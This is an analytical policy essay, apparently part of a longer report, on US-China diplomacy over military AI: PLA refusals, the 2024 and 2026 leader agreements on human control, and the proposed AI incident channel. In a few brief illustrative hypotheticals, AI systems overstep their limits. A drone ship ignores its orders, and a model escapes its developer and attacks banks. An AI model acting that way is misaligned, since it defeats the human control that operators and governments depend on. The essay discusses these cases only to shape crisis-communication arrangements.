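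China's reluctance to discuss military risks does not appear to be limited to AI. In November 2023, the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and reduce the risk of incidents in space. China gave no substantive response and declined a second meeting, a senior State Department official told the Senate on 15 May 2024, the day after the Geneva talks on AI. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports both the testimony and the talks. That spring, China was more willing to discuss AI in general than nuclear weapons.

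China's embassy said that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should first make deep cuts, and its diplomats wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Each government was proposing the measure that suited it. The proposals on launches and hotlines also came through diplomats, so the PLA's dislike of the Pentagon does not fully explain Beijing's reluctance.

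The "explicit refusal" Ratner complained of in December 2024 suggests the same thing. He was discussing China's growing nuclear arsenal, and he saw the same problem in space and cyberspace. Chase said that when officials asked China to explain its nuclear expansion, it mostly did not answer.

Meanwhile, the PLA was discussing unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, crisis communication, and the translation of military terms. This counts against the idea that it rejects anything that makes American operations safer. The PLA seems more willing to talk about how forces behave when they meet than about what its weapons can do or why it is building them. DOD's proposed AI dialogue involved both, and any serious discussion of accidents would soon turn to how the PLA tests its systems. Secrecy is therefore the best single explanation of the 2021 refusal, perhaps combined with a lack of permission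 from above. Leverage explains the later freeze much better than it explains the refusals.

Later events can test these explanations, because they lead to different expectations:

| Main reason for refusing | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Refusing costs little | The PLA joins after public criticism, or after Washington makes its own openness conditional |
| Secrecy protects a weaker military | The PLA accepts general principles but avoids testing and procedures, and opens up as it catches up |
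| Danger deters US operations | The PLA will discuss AI in nuclear weapons sooner than drones and ships near China |
| Contact is leverage | AI talks stop and restart with other military meetings, following disputes over Taiwan or sanctions |
| Trust or permission must come first | Officers discuss military AI after the two presidents agree that they should |
| Chip controls look like containment | Diplomats and officers both hold back, or demand relief, while the controls last |

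A presidential statement of principle would be consistent with several of the explanations in the table. The PLA's behavior afterward would be more informative. If officers had lacked only permission, they would probably begin to discuss how they test and supervise AI. If secrecy was the obstacle, they would probably keep avoiding the subject even with Xi's approval.

### The case for asking Xi directly

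In May 2026, shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed that talks start with the two presidents. In CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, they asked Trump to reaffirm an understanding that Xi had reached with President Biden in 2024, that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries would then work out what this means in practice. Stokes and Remler also wanted the presidents to extend the talks to conventional weapons and order their militaries to settle the details, such as what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or an autonomous drone ship hits another country's vessel.

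If PLA officers need permission, this is the right way to get it. It does less to address secrecy, since Xi may have the same reasons as his generals to hide the PLA's weaknesses. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests keeping disclosure small by using a crisis channel only to find out whether an apparent AI malfunction is real, faked or spreading. During an incident, each side would report details such as the time, the affected sector and the steps it had taken to contain the problem. Neither side would have to explain how the system worked or settle who was to blame.

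Stokes and Remler anticipate the objection that diplomacy encourages Washington to accommodate Beijing. They reply that diplomats can also use talks to deliver warnings and make deterrence clearer. Other skeptics expect any agreement to restrain the United States more than China, and Stokes and Remler concede that China has a poor record of keeping its promises, including a 2015 cybersecurity agreement. They answer that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behavior without giving up capabilities. This is adequate for talks about accidents, which limit nobody's weapons, but it would not be enough for binding rules, because an American policy document does nothing to verify Chinese compliance.

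They also argue, much as Allen did, that the United States would gain even if the attempt failed, because China would look "recalcitrant" if it withdrew. That benefit is probably smaller than it was in 2022, since the United States had itself declined to endorse the A Coruña principles three months earlier.

Their most doubtful claim is that military AI is the "most tractable" part of the AI agenda because both countries want to avoid unintended escalation. According to the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, the two countries' interests in risk reduction are asymmetric, because the United States wants predictable seas and skies for its forces, while China withholds some of that predictability to discourage them from coming. Both governments would presumably like to prevent a nuclear false alarm. They are less likely to agree about the drone ship, because China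 may object to its being there at all.

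## Which talks followed, and whether the Chinese military took part

Since 2023 the two governments have repeatedly agreed to discuss AI, and their militaries have resumed regular meetings after the freeze. Public accounts show little overlap between the two sets of talks. Diplomats, White House staff and economic officials have led the AI talks. PLA officers have discussed crisis communication with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's published summaries of their most recent meetings do not mention AI.

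Such summaries are incomplete. The Pentagon's statement on the September 2021 talks left out Allen's presentation, so its statements on later talks could have left out a discussion of AI too. In the table, "not mentioned" describes only what the governments and the press reported.

| Meeting | Who led (US; China) | PLA or defense ministry | Military AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside summit, November 2023 | Biden; Xi | Only Xi, as its commander | Not mentioned | Agreement to hold government AI talks |
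| Geneva, May 2024 | Chhabra and Center; Yang Tao | No officer among the leaders | Not mentioned | No joint statement |
| Leaders' meeting, November 2024 | Biden; Xi | Only Xi | Yes, for nuclear weapons | Humans to control the decision to use them |
| Defense policy talks, December 2025 | Smith; Major General Ye Jiang | Yes | Not mentioned | No new agreement announced |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Trump; Xi | Only Xi | Not mentioned | Agreement to hold government AI talks |
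| New York trade round, September 2026 | Bessent; He Lifeng | No officer among the leaders | Not mentioned | First AI session in the trade talks |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Trump; Xi | Only Xi | Not mentioned | SI Dialogue and incident channel |
| Crisis communication talks, November 2026 | Carras; Senior Colonel Wang Wei | Yes | Not mentioned | General support for better communication |
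| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Trump; Xi | Only Xi | Yes, in the American account | Humans to be involved in major military actions |

### The first government talks

President Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) names two leaders of the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council staff, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technologies. It calls the delegation "interagency", so it may have included Pentagon staff. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports that Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department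 for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. Allen had said that the Foreign Ministry could not commit the PLA.

The Foreign Ministry listed the topics as the risks of AI technology, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern". The last phrase could cover weapons, but nothing published shows that it did. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* reports that the Americans complained about misuse of the technology by China and others, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

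Before the talks, US officials told reporters that they wanted a channel for hearing how each country saw the risks and did not expect concrete agreements, according to AFP's *US to raise concerns at first China AI talks* (2024). The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

Two outside experts suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a military topic on which the governments might agree. Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, quotes Paul Scharre of CNAS, who pointed out that the United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for any use of nuclear weapons and that China's military had not. He called this "a low bar to clear for agreement on military AI". A week after Geneva, Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI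 Talks*, proposed the same topic for future rounds.

No second round took place before Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout that Lonergan quotes. This was the first known US-China agreement on a military use of AI. It did not immediately improve relations between the defense ministries, since Dong Jun declined to meet Lloyd Austin that same month.

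### Economic officials take over

The governments agreed to try again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the plan in Washington. The Greek newspaper To Vima described it as an agreement to talk about AI safety protocols.

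Bessent also led the first session, held in September 2026 at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. His counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of China's trade negotiations with the United States. Lonergan writes that American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round of talks covered tariffs and plans for a trade council.

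He far outranks Yang, so China had raised the level of the talks, but it had moved them further from anyone who works on military questions. The commerce ministry has no more authority over the PLA than the Foreign Ministry has, and its officials have less reason to know about early warning or escalation.

Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise almost identical. The White House promised the "next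 exchange" by November 2026, and China promised it in November. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the New York session as the first.

At the summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports this agreement separately from the AI channel. It would have been a convenient opportunity to put AI on the militaries' agenda, but there is no public sign that the leaders did so.

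### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that in the dialogue he expected the countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to a Reuters report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Allen thought the PLA was most secretive about testing, but Bessent was referring to models that developers release, which would leave out most military systems.

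The Chinese preview had a similar civilian emphasis and did not mention weapons. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published it as *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China-US AI dialogue discuss?"). People involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side had told the account that the governments left specific problems for November because time was short in September. The account expected the governments to discuss how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. Its examples of a serious incident were a model that gets out of control or escapes.

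It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the session as set for that month. By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the session had taken place or said who attended. Officials may have met quietly around the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, or the session may have been postponed.

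Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this agreement goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it covers conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones.

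The published Chinese account is vaguer and contains no reference to military use. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Bessent's version is still plausible, since a rule for all AI would include weapons, and China's Defense Ministry had called for human control of weapons in March. But the public evidence for a specifically military agreement comes from one American official in a television interview.

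Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that they should be involved in major operations. A ship's defenses that fire automatically at an incoming missile would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

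### Confidence building without the military

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures and should not be judged as arms control. They are meant to make each country less opaque to the other, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. They would not slow either country's AI development or change which country is ahead, and they have no provisions for enforcement or verification. An arms control agreement would have to restrict something, such as the number of autonomous drones a country may deploy, and give the other side some way to check compliance.

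This description is fair, and Bessent's own explanation supports it: he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Critics therefore cannot reasonably fault the channel for failing to restrain China's weapons. But DOD was asking for the same kind of measure in 2021, and the PLA declined, probably because even that would have required some openness.

The countries may also want the channel for different purposes. Lonergan writes that both worry about AI and nuclear decisions, but that China thinks about AI risk partly in terms of the security of its regime and the Communist Party. Beijing might treat a model that spreads forbidden political material as a serious incident, while Washington might not. The governments have not said what would count, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear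 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would tell the other.

It also seems that neither government has said who will staff it, which matters a good deal for its military value. Suppose that economic officials answer the calls, and that a Chinese drone ship ignores its orders and heads for an American destroyer. PLA officers would have to explain the malfunction to a civilian ministry, and the message would then go through the Treasury and the Pentagon to the destroyer, which the drone ship might reach first. However, the same officials would be well placed to deal with a commercial model that escaped its developer and began attacking banks.

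The channel could still help in a military emergency if PLA officers had access to it, or if its staff could connect a caller to them immediately. Such an arrangement would be consistent with Lonergan's account of the American proposal, which refers to national security incidents, and with the final wording, which does not exclude military systems.

### What the militaries discussed

The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, the forum where Allen had presented, took place in Washington on 15 and 16 December 2025. Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, met Major General Ye Jiang, a deputy director of the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation. Ye held the same post as the general who led the Chinese side in 2021. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), Smith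 asked for a wider range of contacts to support strategic stability and calm crises.

An AI risk reduction dialogue would fit that request well, but the readout does not mention AI. It also gives only Smith's side of the conversation, so it does not show whether Ye refused anything. The Pentagon may have stopped asking about AI, or it may have asked and left that out of the readout, as it did in 2021.

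The next opportunity came on 2 and 3 November 2026, when the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group met in Washington, five weeks after the leaders promised faster work on military crisis communications. Cynthia Carras of the Pentagon's China office and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the PLA's international cooperation office led the delegations, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). They discussed additional channels and how to communicate quickly, and agreed that practical measures were important. The summary does not mention AI or the incident channel the two presidents had just created.

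That omission is more surprising than the one in December. The working group exists to decide who calls whom in a crisis, and it met a few weeks before the AI dialogue was due to decide how incident reports would work. If the governments meant the AI channel to cover military systems, the working group would need to connect it to the existing military lines. Its members may have discussed this privately.

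The two militaries also hold talks on safety at sea and in the air, where officers already go over encounters between vessels and aircraft. Those talks would suit a discussion of the drone ship but would be poorly suited to early-warning software, which belongs to a different part of the PLA.

### What Track 2 can add

Private experts have discussed AI and security for longer than the governments have. R. David Edelman, an American participant, has taken part in one such dialogue for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a 2026 podcast, he and Ryan Hass discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, which worry people in both countries. Another group met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes the participants as influential experts with close government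 ties, and their exchange as deeper than the official talks.

Some of this work is directly about the military. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, an American and a Chinese author each suggest steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The official AI talks have produced nothing comparable in public.

But participants in these meetings cannot make promises for the PLA, so Allen warned against inferring policy from their remarks. Even a retired general has no authority over serving officers, and a Chinese participant who says that the PLA tests its systems carefully may not know whether it does.

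Track 2 can prepare ideas for officials to adopt later. Outside experts were recommending human control of nuclear weapons six months before Biden and Xi agreed on it. Officials could easily have thought of it themselves, so the timing does not prove that the experts persuaded anyone. Still, it shows that an idea can move from a think tank to a presidential statement without any known AI talks between the two militaries in the meantime.

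### Whether leaders can replace the officers

The 2024 nuclear statement is the best evidence against Allen's view that nothing replaces direct talks between DOD and the PLA. In May 2024, Scharre pointed out that China's military had made no pledge about nuclear weapons. By November its commander had endorsed the principle, so on that question the PLA's unwillingness to discuss AI with the Pentagon did not matter.

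Allen does not seem to have said publicly whether this or any later talks have changed his mind. He could fairly reply that the leaders chose an easy case. Scharre had called it a low bar, and neither government was known to want a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. An agreement to do what both sides already intended is weak evidence that presidents can settle harder questions without their officers.

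The statement also does not address the false alarm Allen describes, in which humans order the strike. To make this mistake less likely, specialists would have to discuss what the software was trained on, what commanders see on their screens and how they can check an alert in the few minutes available. Xi could order the PLA to hold these discussions, but he could hardly conduct them himself at a summit.

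There is little sign that Xi has given such an order. The Pentagon's account of the December 2025 talks, held more than a year after the nuclear statement, does not mention AI. If PLA officers had lacked only political permission in 2021, Xi's endorsement should have made the nuclear part of the subject safer to raise. The omission is only weak evidence that secrecy, rather than a lack of permission, explains the refusal, because endorsing a principle does not authorize officers to discuss it and the Pentagon's account may be incomplete.

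The Shenzhen understanding is too recent for this kind of test. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi have now done part of what Stokes and Remler recommended, by extending the principle to conventional operations. Stokes and Remler also recommended that the presidents have their militaries work out the details. Someone has to decide which actions are "major", and whether a commander who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is really involved. Treasury and commerce officials are not equipped to decide this. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and could give the task to their officers then.
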